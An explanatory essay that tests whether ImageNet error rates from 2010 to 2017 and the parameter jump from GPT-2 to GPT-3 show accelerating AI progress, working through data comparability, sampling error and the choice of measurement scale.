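# Do gains such as ImageNet error rates and GPT-2 to GPT-3 parameter growth show accelerating AI progress?

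## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

People who say that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is accelerating mean that AI systems are improving faster than they used to. They often support the claim with two pairs of numbers from 2011 to 2020, when neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules) became the dominant method in the field. The first pair comes from a yearly image-recognition competition built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The winning program's error rate fell from 25.8% in 2011 to 2.25% in 2017. The second pair gives the sizes of two language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Its successor GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion.

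Whether these figures show acceleration depends on what each one measures and on what "acceleration" means. People ordinarily use the word for several different claims, some of which need much less evidence than others.

### What the numbers measure

The ImageNet figures come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the competition (ILSVRC) worked. The organisers gave every team the same training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and a separate set of test photographs without labels. Each team trained its program, ran it on the test photographs and sent the answers to a server, which scored them against a hidden key.

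Top-5 error is the share of photographs whose correct label is not among a program's five guesses. Programs could make five guesses because a photograph of a dog on a sofa, for example, may be labeled with only one of the two. Out of 10,000 photographs, an error of 25.8% means 2,580 misses, and an error of 2.25% means 225. Random guessing would miss about 9,950.

The OpenAI figures are instead counts of parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. During training, a computer feeds the model some text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A model's size is its number of parameters, and *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, puts GPT-3 at 117 times the size of GPT-2.

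A model's size is closely related to its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Researchers count these in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Training compute grows with the number of parameters, because a bigger model needs more arithmetic for each piece of text, and with the amount of data. Henshall (2023) reports in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* that the Perceptron Mark I of 1957, which could learn to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, took around 700,000 operations to train. OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁵.

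An error rate measures a result, how well a program did on a task, whereas a parameter count measures an input, like the compute, data and algorithms that Henshall lists as the drivers of progress. A company with enough money can choose to make its model a hundred times larger before anyone knows how much the extra size will improve its performance. It is easy to move from inputs to results without noticing. *ai is advancing fast*, an online introduction to the subject, lists several factors that are growing exponentially, including a rise of billions of times between 2010 and 2024 in the computing power behind the largest models, and then moves on to AI having become smarter. That may well be right, but the growth of an input does not by itself show how fast results are improving, let alone whether the improvement is accelerating.

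Progress on any one measure is also not the same as AI progress as a whole. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), calls the winning ImageNet error "a fair proxy for the field's progress", meaning the field of computer vision. For language, *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) is much more wary of such proxies. It points to programs that scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The best systems could not get past 50% on the later rounds of a new version of the task, for which people had written examples specifically to fool such programs. A single benchmark can also understate progress. *The Scaling Hypothesis* finds it odd that the standard language benchmarks largely failed to capture what was new about GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in its input without further training.

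### Fast progress, a jump, and acceleration

Three ideas from elementary mechanics help to keep the possible claims apart. The level is the value of a measure at a given date, such as a top-5 error of 25.8% in 2011. The rate is the change in level per unit of time. Between 2011 and 2017 the winning error fell by 23.55 percentage points in six years, so the average rate was

(25.8 − 2.25) / 6 ≈ 3.9 points per year.

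The change of rate is the rate in one period minus the rate in an earlier one. Progress accelerates when its rate, measured on a stated scale, rises over time.

"AI progress is fast" is a claim only about the rate of progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made such a claim to a United States Senate subcommittee in July 2023, when he said that the most important thing to understand about AI was "how fast it is moving". According to Henshall's report of the hearing, Amodei also warned that AI could within two or three years give a wide range of people scientific know-how that even experts lacked. He made that forecast on the condition that progress continued at the same rate, so one can be very alarmed about AI without believing that progress is accelerating.

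Some evidence fits this description. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) studied many long-run measures of AI, including patents, publications and benchmark scores, and found exponential growth "at roughly constant rates over long periods", which means that a quantity is multiplied by roughly the same factor in each equal stretch of time. They estimate that publications and patents doubled about every ten years, and computing resources about every two. A quantity can grow as fast as computing resources did without its doubling time getting shorter.

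The definition says "on a stated scale" because the choice of scale can determine whether progress counts as accelerating. A quantity that runs 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years grows by a larger amount each year but by the same factor. For ImageNet, the choice can reverse the conclusion. The blog post *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) abandoned an earlier judgement that image recognition was slowing down after plotting the logarithm of the error instead. The worked examples below use percentage points per year only because that scale is the easiest to follow by hand.

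A jump is a one-off gain larger than the earlier trend predicts, whether or not the later trend is faster. Suppose the error on some benchmark falls by 2 points a year for five years, by 10 points in the sixth, and by 2 points a year from then on. The sixth year's gain is a jump, because it is 8 points larger than the trend predicted. An observer in the seventh year could reasonably say that something important had happened, but would not yet have reason to expect faster progress in the eighth.

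Acceleration is a stronger claim than either of these. It requires the rate to be higher in a later period than in an earlier one, and the difference to last for more than one step.

### Why two points cannot show acceleration

Acceleration is an increase in the rate of progress, so showing it requires comparing at least two rates. Measurements at two dates give only one average rate and therefore cannot establish acceleration, however far apart the dates are or however large the improvement between them.

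The three series in this table are inventions. Each starts and ends at the true ImageNet figures for 2011 and 2017.

| Invented series | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | Fall in each two-year stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25.80% | 17.95% | 10.10% | 2.25% | 7.85, 7.85, 7.85 points |
| Slowing | 25.80% | 12.95% | 5.10% | 2.25% | 12.85, 7.85, 2.85 points |
| Speeding up | 25.80% | 22.95% | 15.10% | 2.25% | 2.85, 7.85, 12.85 points |

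All three rows have the same error rates in 2011 and 2017, and so the same average improvement of 3.9 points a year. Those two columns alone can't show whether progress was steady, slowing or speeding up. But a forecaster in 2015 who extended the latest stretch would have predicted a 2017 error of 2.25% in the steady series, 7.25% in the one that speeds up, and below zero in the slowing one. An error below zero is impossible, which suggests that the method of counting may be at fault.

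Real benchmarks also show different patterns of progress. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) sorts benchmarks by how their best scores changed over time. Its example of continuous growth is ImageNet, its example of stagnation is UCF101 (a test of recognising human actions in video), and its example of stagnation followed by a burst is PROTEINS (a test of classifying protein structures). "Continuous growth" rules out a long standstill, but the yearly gains could have been growing or shrinking.

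A third data point, such as 2014 between 2011 and 2017, makes it possible to compare the two halves of the period. On the steady path, the error in 2014 would be about 14%. If that year's winner had an error of 13%, the error would have fallen by 12.8 percentage points in the first half and 10.75 in the second, and progress would seem to have slowed. At 15%, the falls would be 10.8 and 12.75, and progress would seem to have accelerated. A serious test needs the full series because a change of one percentage point in a single year's result can reverse the answer.

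The same reasoning applies to the GPT models. A 117-fold increase in parameters in about fifteen months is nearly seven doublings, or roughly one every two months, but this is only one growth rate. Calling it an acceleration requires knowing how fast the largest models were growing before February 2019 and whether the faster growth continued after May 2020. Even the more modest claim that GPT-3 was a jump requires an earlier trend, and GPT-2 alone is not enough to establish one.

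### The argument in print

*The Scaling Hypothesis* contains a much-quoted version of the argument, in which Gwern writes that "the accelerating pace of the last 10 years" should wake readers from their complacency. This sentence ends a review of the decade. According to the essay, the people who genuinely believed in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) in 2010 would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room, and a curious person might have read about networks of one or two million parameters that recognised handwritten digits. In 2012, AlexNet, a network that a graduate student had trained on two consumer graphics cards, won the ImageNet competition. By 2020 there was a model with 175 billion parameters.

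The passage cites no ImageNet error rates. It gives two parameter counts, one from each end of the decade, and two points are not enough to show acceleration. Gwern also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that research on intelligent machines had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years and predicted that things would go much faster in the next 50. This quotation suits a claim of acceleration better because it compares two periods, though the passage gives no measured series to support it.

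*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an essay on an online forum, makes a related case by combining trends. It takes the efficiency of image-recognition methods, on which the compute needed for a given result had halved about every 16 months, and sets it beside the compute in the largest models, which it has growing about tenfold a year from 2012 through to GPT-3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about seventeenfold a year, far above what either trend gives alone. It is worth noticing, though, that the product of two steady exponentials is another steady exponential. The combined curve is steeper, and it is seventeenfold again the year after. (A later note in the essay itself expresses less confidence about progress in methods.)

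The version of the claim that best fits the definition compares many benchmarks instead of two dates on one. Kiela and colleagues observed that programs once took decades to overtake estimates of human performance on a benchmark and now routinely did so within a few years. *Dynatask* (2022) reports that ImageNet and older benchmarks for handwritten digits and recorded speech took several years to saturate, while the language benchmarks SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE took about a year. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The newer tests may have been easier, or their makers may have published them when programs were already close to solving them. GLUE at least did not look that way in advance, since Kiela and colleagues note that its creators considered a solution beyond the methods of the time. Kiela and colleagues spent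 most of their paper arguing that programs had not come near to human command of language.

More recently, researchers have stated the claim in terms of specific measures and tested whether the trend has changed. In an April 2026 report, the research organisation Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, according to the summary in its publications list, *Our latest work*.

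### The claim at its strongest

A defender of the two original examples can make a better argument by starting before 2011 than by relying on the endpoints. For much of the twentieth century, on Moravec's account, research on intelligent machines made hardly any progress. Then, in six years, the winning error on a hard image recognition test fell by a factor of more than eleven, to below the roughly 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives for a trained human. The language benchmarks that came next lasted about a year each. In 2020, a model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor could learn from examples in its input, an ability that, on Gwern's reading, the predecessor had lacked. Each episode took less time than the one before or reached further, and the inputs that made them possible were still growing. Models might have mastered one test quickly because it happened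 to be easy, but it would be a strange coincidence if the same were true of so many others.

A testable version of the claim is that progress on a named measure and scale was faster over a later period than over an earlier one, by more than the usual variation from year to year and for longer than a single step. Testing this with ImageNet requires the results for every year of the contest and some idea of how low the error could go. Testing it with GPT-3 requires the sizes of the largest models before and after it, and a measurement of how much a model improves when it grows a hundredfold.

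## Assembling the full ImageNet series, 2010 to 2017

The ImageNet competition ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised it, describe the first five years, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) charts all eight. The table gives each year's lowest top-5 error among programs trained only on the photographs the organisers provided.

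| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | What it did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two American universities | 28.2% | Encoded hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures, then sorted them with a conventional classifier |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox's European research centre) | 25.8% | Used very long numerical summaries of each picture, in compressed form |
| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto), with AlexNet | 16.4% | Trained a deep neural network directly on the pixels |
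| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Averaged several large networks, and chose their design by visualising what the layers responded to |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | Made the network deeper and wider at little extra computing cost |
| 2015 | MSRA (Microsoft Research) | 3.57% | Went up to 152 layers, with shortcuts that carry signals past some of them |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen (a Chinese police research institute) | 2.99% | Combined several networks, as some earlier winners had |
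| 2017 | WMW (the company Momenta and the University of Oxford) | 2.25% | Added small units that re-weight a network's internal features for each picture |

About four-fifths of the percentage-point fall in error between 2011 and 2017 came by 2014. The 2014 error was 6.7%, less than half of what it would have been if the error had fallen by the same number of points each year. Interpreting this pattern requires first checking that the eight annual error rates measure the same thing.

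### Which years share a dataset

The competition always had 1,000 categories, but some of them changed in the early years. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers replaced 321 in 2011, when they began testing whether programs could locate objects as well as name them. They removed categories such as "New Zealand beach", which are hard to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds, to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart.

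After that the list stayed fixed. ImageNet (2015) described the 2015 classification dataset as unchanged since 2012, and Park and colleagues gave a total of 1,431,167 photographs for both 2012 and 2017. So only the six results from 2012 onward use the same dataset. The popular starting point, 25.8% in 2011, used a different one.

The organisers compared all the years anyway, reasoning that the size of the task had barely changed. Some laboratories entered in both 2011 and 2012, which allows a rough check. According to the team descriptions in ImageNet (2012), XRCE's new training method was about 2% better than its previous one, yet its error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%. The University of Amsterdam's 2012 system had about 8% lower error than its 2011 system on the same practice images, but the team's competition error fell by less than 5%, from 31.0% to 29.6%. Both results suggest that the 2012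 categories were slightly harder, perhaps because they included more dog breeds. If so, AlexNet's lead over the 2011 winner was larger than the table shows.

The Toronto team also ran a version of its network on the 2010 test photographs, whose answers the organisers had since released. It missed 17.0% of them, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for a method of the kind that won in 2011. The network's 8.7-point lead over the 2011-style method on the same photographs is close to the 9.4 points between the 2011 and 2012 winners, so the changes of category did not cause the big improvement in 2012.

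### Results with outside data

Some teams also trained on photographs from elsewhere, and the organisers marked those results separately. The figure usually quoted for AlexNet, 15.3%, is one of them. The Toronto team averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which it had first trained on a larger ImageNet release of about 15 million photographs. With the provided photographs alone, its error rate was 16.4%. Clarifai's error rate was 11.2% with outside data and 11.7% without.

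These differences are small relative to the error rates but matter when calculating yearly gains. On provided data, the winning error fell by 4.7 points between 2012 and 2013. Comparing AlexNet's outside-data score with Clarifai's provided-data score gives a fall of only 3.6 points, and the opposite mismatch gives 5.2. Using AlexNet's outside-data score, the popular 15.3%, also raises the 2012 gain from 9.4 points to 10.5. Mixing that score with provided-data scores for other years therefore makes AlexNet look more exceptional and the following year's progress look slower.

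Using only outside-data results would be no safer. The best of them in 2014 was 11.4%, slightly worse than Clarifai's a year before, because the strongest teams had not entered that track. Progress would seem to have stopped in the year when Google almost halved the error on provided data. Russakovsky and colleagues mixed the two kinds of result once. They restricted their comparison to provided data, but for localization, a related task, they start from a 2012 error of 33.5%, which was the Toronto team's score with outside data. Its score on provided data was 34.2%.

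### Sampling error and repeated tries

A program's score depends a little on which photographs are in the test. Russakovsky and colleagues measured this effect with a method called the bootstrap. They drew 100,000 photographs at random from the 100,000 in the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some came up more than once and others not at all. They computed the program's error on this new set and repeated the procedure at least 20,000 times. For GoogLeNet, the middle 99.9% of results ran from 6.40% to 6.92%.

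A textbook formula gives the same interval. If a program misses a share *p* of *n* photographs, the typical size of the sampling error, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For GoogLeNet this is

√(0.0666 × 0.9334 / 100,000) ≈ 0.00079,

or 0.079 percentage points. A 99.9% interval extends about 3.3 standard errors either way, which is 0.26 points. The same calculation gives 3.37 to 3.76% for the 2015 winner, 2.81 to 3.17% for 2016 and 2.10 to 2.41% for 2017. From 2012 on, no two winners' intervals overlap, so bad luck in the choice of photographs can't explain why one year's winner did worse than the next.

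Rankings within a single year are less certain. ImageNet's results show that in 2015 Microsoft's program missed 3,567 of the 100,000 photographs and the runner-up missed 3,581, and that in 2016 the top two were 40 photographs apart. Either contest could easily have gone the other way on a new set of photographs.

The trend is less certain than the narrow intervals may suggest, because they describe only how one finished program would score on other samples of similar photographs. The trend also depends on things the bootstrap doesn't measure: who entered each year, whether a good idea was ready by the deadline, and how well a network happened to turn out in training. Six comparable results give only five yearly gains, so one unusual year can change their pattern even if each result is precise.

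The number of entries also affects the winning score, because the best of many entries tends to beat the best of a few. Park and colleagues counted 35, 15, 29, 81, 123, 157, 172 and 115 entries in the years from 2010 to 2017. Those totals cover every task, so they exaggerate the growth in classification. All 35 entries in 2010 were for classification, the only task that year. Classification attracted 16 of the 29 entries in 2012, and classification and localization together had 42 of the 115 in 2017. The largest gain in the table came in a year with few entries.

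Extra tries can lower the best error through luck alone. Suppose 200 programs all have a true error of 3.57%, and their luck with the test photographs is independent. The best of them will score about 2.7 standard errors below the true figure on average, or 0.16 points. This is trivial compared with the gains up to 2015, but it's more than a quarter of the 0.58-point gain in 2016. Real entries all face the same photographs and often share designs, so the effect on them is probably smaller. Having more teams also makes it more likely that somebody will find a better method. Such an improvement is real, but it is partly due to more people working on the problem.

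Repeated tries are a more serious problem when a team uses the scores to adjust its program, so the organisers allowed two submissions a week to the server that held the hidden answers. In June 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had made at least 200 submissions through at least 30 accounts in under six months, when the limit allowed fewer than 50. *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015) reports that the organisers said this gave the team a potentially significant advantage. Matthew Zeiler, the founder of Clarifai, explained in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) that a team that knows the test set can tune its model to it. Baidu apologised for what it called a mistake, and none of the eight winning scores is Baidu's.

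### How much rests on one entry

In 2012 the second-best team, ISI from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winning 25.8%. Without AlexNet, the work of a single team in Toronto, the first three winning errors would have been 28.2%, 25.8% and 26.2%, and observers could reasonably have thought that image recognition had stopped improving. AlexNet beat ISI's program on nearly all categories, according to ImageNet's own analysis, so its lead did not come from a few favourable ones.

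Putting the best score of the second-placed team beside the winner's shows what depends on that team.

| Year | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.58% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 3.03% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 2.48% |

The winning error rate fell most in 2012, by 9.4 points, but the second-place rate fell most in 2013, by 13.2 points. By then the great majority of teams had switched to deep networks like Toronto's. From 2013 on, the gap between first and second place was never more than 1.3 points, so removing any one team would barely change the later part of the series. A statistical test for a change of pace would date the change to 2012 or 2013 depending on whether it used first-place or second-place results, and a one-year difference matters with so few years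 on either side.

### Localization and detection

The same competition included two other tasks, whose results are quoted much less often. In localization, a program gets five guesses at the name of the main object and the box that surrounds it. The organisers count the answer as correct if at least one guess has the right name and a box whose overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. In detection, a program must find every object from 200 categories. Its score is the mean average precision, which is higher when the program finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

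| Year | Localization error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 42.5% | – |
| 2012 | 34.2% | – |
| 2013 | 29.9% | 22.6% |
| 2014 | 25.3% | 37.2% (43.9% with outside data) |
| 2015 | 9.0% | 62.1% |
| 2016 | 7.7% | 66.3% |
| 2017 | 6.2% | 73.2% |

Localization error fell by 8.3 points in 2012, the year of AlexNet, and by 16.3 points in 2015. Microsoft's team won both the localization and classification tasks in 2015, but classification error fell by only about 3 points that year. The second-best localization team also had less than half the previous year's best error, at 12.3%. Someone using localization to measure progress in computer vision would date the breakthrough to 2015, three years later than the usual account does.

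The two tasks can also require different work. WMW won the 2017 classification task without drawing any bounding boxes, and ImageNet lists its localization error as 59%.

In detection, the year of the largest gain depends on which 2014 result one uses. With GoogLeNet's outside-data score of 43.9%, the gains are 21.3 points in 2014 and 18.2 in 2015. With the best provided-data score, 37.2%, the gains are 14.6 points in 2014 and 24.9 in 2015. Neither comparison is quite fair, because GoogLeNet's outside data were the competition's own classification photographs, and by 2015 the provided-data results included programs that had also trained on those photographs. The test also changed. The organisers planned to replace some of the test images in 2015, according to a copy of their announcement posted by johncliu (2015), *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2015 (ILSVRC2015)*, and they added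 5,500 new ones in 2017.

Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the effects of additional training data and better methods on the rise from 22.6% to 43.9%. The organisers had added 60,658 fully labelled training photographs in 2014. When the Amsterdam team trained its 2013 program on the enlarged set and changed nothing else, its score rose from 22.6% to 26.3%. A different program, R-CNN, gained 3.1 points from the same change. Training on the classification photographs as well added 1.3 points to the score of a 2013 program from NEC and 3.4 points to that of Amsterdam's 2014 program. To isolate the effect of methods, the organisers compared Amsterdam's old and new programs on the same 2014 data and found that the score rose from 26.3% to 32.0%. They concluded that the overall rise came from better algorithms and not merely from more data.

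Better methods account for less than half of the Amsterdam team's improvement. Its best score rose by 12.8 points in a year, from 22.6% to 35.4%, with 7.1 points coming from the two kinds of additional data and 5.7 from better methods. Russakovsky and colleagues give no such breakdown for GoogLeNet. If data were worth about 7 points to Google too, methods would account for two-thirds of the 21.3-point rise, but a stronger network may gain more from the same extra photographs. The classification series does not have this problem from 2012 on, because everyone competing on provided data had the same 1.28 million training photographs each year.

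## Choosing the scale on which to measure the rate

Cutting a program's error rate from 25.8% to 24.8% removes about one mistake in 26, while cutting it from 2% to 1% removes half of them, though both are gains of one percentage point. In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020), the research group AI Impacts doubts that the percentage of wrong answers falls in a straight line over time, since going from 50% to 49% should be easier than halving an error rate of 2%. Whether progress on ImageNet slowed down or sped up between 2011 and 2017 depends on how one measures such gains.

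### Four scales for an error rate

Here *e* is the error rate as a fraction, so 6.7% is 0.067, and ln is the natural logarithm, which turns equal ratios into equal differences. For a program whose error has just fallen from 20% to 10%, the last column of the table gives the error it would reach with one more step of the same size.

| Scale | Formula | Steps that count as equal | Next step after 20% → 10% |
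|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | *e* | The same number of percentage points | 0% |
| Log-odds | ln(*e*/(1 − *e*)) | The same factor in the ratio of wrong to right answers | 4.7% |
| Log | ln *e* | The same share of the remaining mistakes | 5% |
| Reciprocal | 1/*e* | The same number of extra photographs per mistake | 6.7% |

The raw error rate is a reasonable scale when every mistake does equal harm, because a one-point fall then prevents the same amount of harm at any starting rate. It works poorly for extrapolation, though, because an error rate that kept falling by the same number of points each year would eventually go below zero.

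The log scale makes sense if halving the error is about equally hard at any level. Steady progress on this scale means that the error halves at regular intervals.

Log-odds suit a measure that runs from near-total failure to near-total success. A fall in the error rate from 99% to 98% counts as much as a fall from 2% to 1%, because each roughly doubles the odds of success. Chess ratings use a scale of this kind, on which a 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. When the error rate *e* is low, 1 − *e* is close to 1, so the log-odds of an error, log(*e*/(1 − *e*)), are close to log *e*.

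The reciprocal of the error rate is the average number of photographs a program classifies per mistake, which was about 4 for the 2011 ImageNet winner and 44 for the 2017 winner. It is the natural scale when the concern is how long a program can work without making a mistake.

### The same data, three verdicts

The period from 2011 to 2017 splits evenly at 2014, when the winning error was 6.7%.

| Scale | 2011 | 2014 | 2017 | Change per year, 2011–2014 | Change per year, 2014–2017 | Verdict |
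|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error, in points | 25.8 | 6.7 | 2.25 | −6.4 | −1.5 | Slowing |
| Log-odds | −1.06 | −2.63 | −3.77 | −0.53 | −0.38 | Mild slowing |
| Log | −1.35 | −2.70 | −3.79 | −0.45 | −0.36 | Mild slowing |
| Reciprocal | 3.9 | 14.9 | 44.4 | +3.7 | +9.8 | Speeding up |

The same error rates show progress either slowing or speeding up after 2014, depending on the scale. In percentage points, progress was less than a quarter as fast as before. On the log scale, it was about four-fifths as fast. The earlier fall of 0.45 a year means that each year's winner made about 36% fewer mistakes than the last, and the later fall of 0.36 means about 30% fewer. On the reciprocal scale, progress was more than twice as fast as before.

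The year of the split matters too. On the log scale, the halving time is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 divided by the yearly fall. If the first period runs to 2015, when the winning error was 3.57%, the yearly fall is

ln(25.8/3.57) / 4 ≈ 0.49 before 2015, and ln(3.57/2.25) / 2 ≈ 0.23 after it.

Error therefore halved about every 1.4 years up to 2015 and about every 3 years after that, so the slowing is no longer mild. From 2012 to 2017, the winners cut the previous year's error by 36%, 29%, 43%, 47%, 16% and 25%. Moving the split from 2014 to 2015 changes the result because it moves the 47% cut, made in 2015, from the later period to the earlier one. The reciprocal of error still speeds up with the later split, but by less, from 6.0 to 8.2 a year.

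### A change of scale, and of mind

In January 2017, Sarah Constantin judged that image recognition was "slowing down", because each year's gain in accuracy was smaller than the last. She withdrew the claim that February in *more on progress in image recognition*, where she plotted the negative logarithm of the error, which rises as error falls, for six image-recognition benchmarks and again for ImageNet. Nearly all the plots rose over time, some in clear straight lines.

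In Constantin's data, switching to a log scale turns a slowdown on ImageNet into a speed-up. The winning error fell by 5.5 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2013 and by 2.9 a year between 2013 and 2016, but its logarithm fell by 0.29 a year in the first period and 0.45 in the second. Some slowdowns remain on the log scale. By her figures, the best error on MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to about 0.4% within five years and then took more than ten years to halve again. She listed MNIST as a possible exception.

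She gave three reasons of unequal strength for preferring the log. One was that accuracy has to flatten out as it nears 100%, however quickly the mistakes disappear. That is a sound reason to distrust raw percentages, but it doesn't favor the log over log-odds or the reciprocal, which have no such limit either.

She also found it more natural to count an exponential fall in error towards zero as linear progress. This assumes that zero error is achievable, which it may not be if the answer key contains mistakes. The straightness of the log plot gives this view only limited support, because almost any steadily falling series of seven points will look fairly straight. A straight line fitted to the ImageNet results from 2010 to 2016 accounts for about 97% of the variation on the log scale and 95% on the raw percentage scale.

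Forecasting distinguishes the scales better. Extending each line by one year predicts a 2017 error of −4.9% on the raw percentage scale, 1.9% on the log scale and 2.9% on the reciprocal scale. The actual error was 2.25%. The log scale, which Constantin chose, was slightly more accurate than the reciprocal and far more accurate than the raw percentage, though a single year is a weak test.

Her remaining reason was about computing power. Moore's law, the doubling of what a chip can do about every two years, multiplies the available computing power by a constant factor each year. If error also falls by a constant factor each year, each doubling of computing power seems to bring the same proportional improvement. The reasoning is valid only if the computing power behind the winning programs followed Moore's law and nothing else drove the gains.

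Neither condition held. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, trace much of the tenfold yearly growth in the computing behind leading AI systems to researchers running more machines for longer. AlexNet's two graphics cards ran for five to six days. NoisyStudent, an image-recognition program of 2019, took about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips six days. Comparing many published programs, they also estimated that the computing used in training grows as roughly the 14th power of 1/*e*. Halving the error would then take 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as much computing. Moore's law would need 28 years to supply that, and tenfold growth a little over four, yet the winning ImageNet error halved about every 1.7 years between 2011 and 2017. (The comparison is rough, because their estimate uses top-1 error, which allows a program only one guess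 and falls more slowly.)

Better methods accounted for much of the rest of the improvement. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a model to 124 image-recognition programs and divided the improvement among computing, data and methods. For the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the network design that won in 2015, they credited about 65% to methods and 35% to computing. Progress could therefore follow a straight line over time on the log scale even if computing power alone brought quite poor returns. Constantin was right to stop using the raw percentage, but the line she found could not show that adding hardware alone would continue it.

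### What could justify a scale

One possible justification for a scale is that equal steps on it are equally hard to achieve. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher who spent about five years at Tesla, describes making a system reliable as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Each nine divides the error by ten, so his rule supports measuring error on a log scale. However, the rule is based on one engineer's experience rather than a measurement.

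*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) measures the effect of training data by training networks on ImageNet samples of 1 to 800 photographs per category. With fewer than about 25 per category, the networks did little better than guessing. Beyond that, top-5 error fell in proportion to *m*^(−0.488), where *m* is the number of training photographs. Doubling *m* multiplies the error by 2^(−0.488) ≈ 0.71, so each doubling removes about 29% of the remaining mistakes, which is the constant share that the log scale requires.

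This is decent but limited support. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of such experiments, finds that most lack statistical tests and comparisons with other formulas, and it accepts the power law (a formula of the kind *m*^(−0.488)) only as a good candidate. The experiment also measures the effect of adding training data, whereas the ImageNet teams had a fixed set of training photographs from 2012 on.

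Even a perfectly reliable law relating error to training data would not settle which scale to use. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that in simple theoretical models error typically falls as *n*^(−1/2) or *n*^(−1), where *n* is the number of training examples. If error falls as *n*^(−1) and a program needs 5,000 examples to reach an error of 20%, it needs 10,000 to reach 10% and 15,000 to reach 6.7%. These two improvements are equal on the reciprocal scale, which suits someone who measures effort by the number of examples added. On the log scale, which suits someone who measures effort in doublings, the next equal step after 10% ends at 5%, with 20,000 examples.

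One could instead tie the scale to the resources spent. Computing has grown so fast that it is more sensible to measure its growth in ratios. Thompson and colleagues fitted two formulas to the ImageNet results. Under the polynomial formula, each tenfold increase in computing removes the same share of errors, which favours the log scale. Under the exponential formula, judging from its projections, each tenfold increase adds the same amount to 1/*e*, which favours the reciprocal scale. The two formulas fit the past results about equally well, so those results cannot settle the choice of scale, even though the formulas' projections differ enormously. Reducing the top-1 error from 11.5%, the best at the time, to 5% would take about 10⁵ times as much computing under the polynomial formula and 10¹³ times as much under the exponential one.

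One way around the problem might be to fix the error rate and measure how quickly the computing needed to reach it falls. The 16-month halving time in *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* is measured this way, with AlexNet's error as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu found that such estimates can vary about tenfold depending on the target. If the target is easy, early designs can reach it with a moderate amount of extra computing, so better methods seem to have saved little. If it is hard, early designs might never reach it with any practical amount of computing, so nearly all the progress is attributed to better methods. The analyst must therefore choose a target instead of a scale, and the answer depends just as heavily on that choice.

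Practical value can give a clear answer, but the answer depends on the use. Suppose an archive uses a program to label its photographs and pays someone to correct the mistakes. The ImageNet winners of 2011, 2014 and 2017 would make 258, 67 and about 22 mistakes per thousand photographs. The archive would need 191 fewer corrections per thousand after the first three years of progress, and a further 45 or so fewer after the next three. For the archive, progress slowed, and raw error is the right scale.

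Now suppose that one mistake spoils a whole job. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out what happens when a program gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of the earlier steps, and never repairs an error. Its chance of getting through *H* steps is *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and solving for *H* gives

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

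With *s* at one half, *H* for the ImageNet winners was about 2 photographs in 2011, 10 in 2014 and 30 in 2017. At low error rates *H* is close to 0.69/*e*, so it grows in proportion to 1/*e*. Sinha and colleagues argue that for this reason benchmarks made of short tasks may make progress falsely appear to be slowing, since small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a program can finish.

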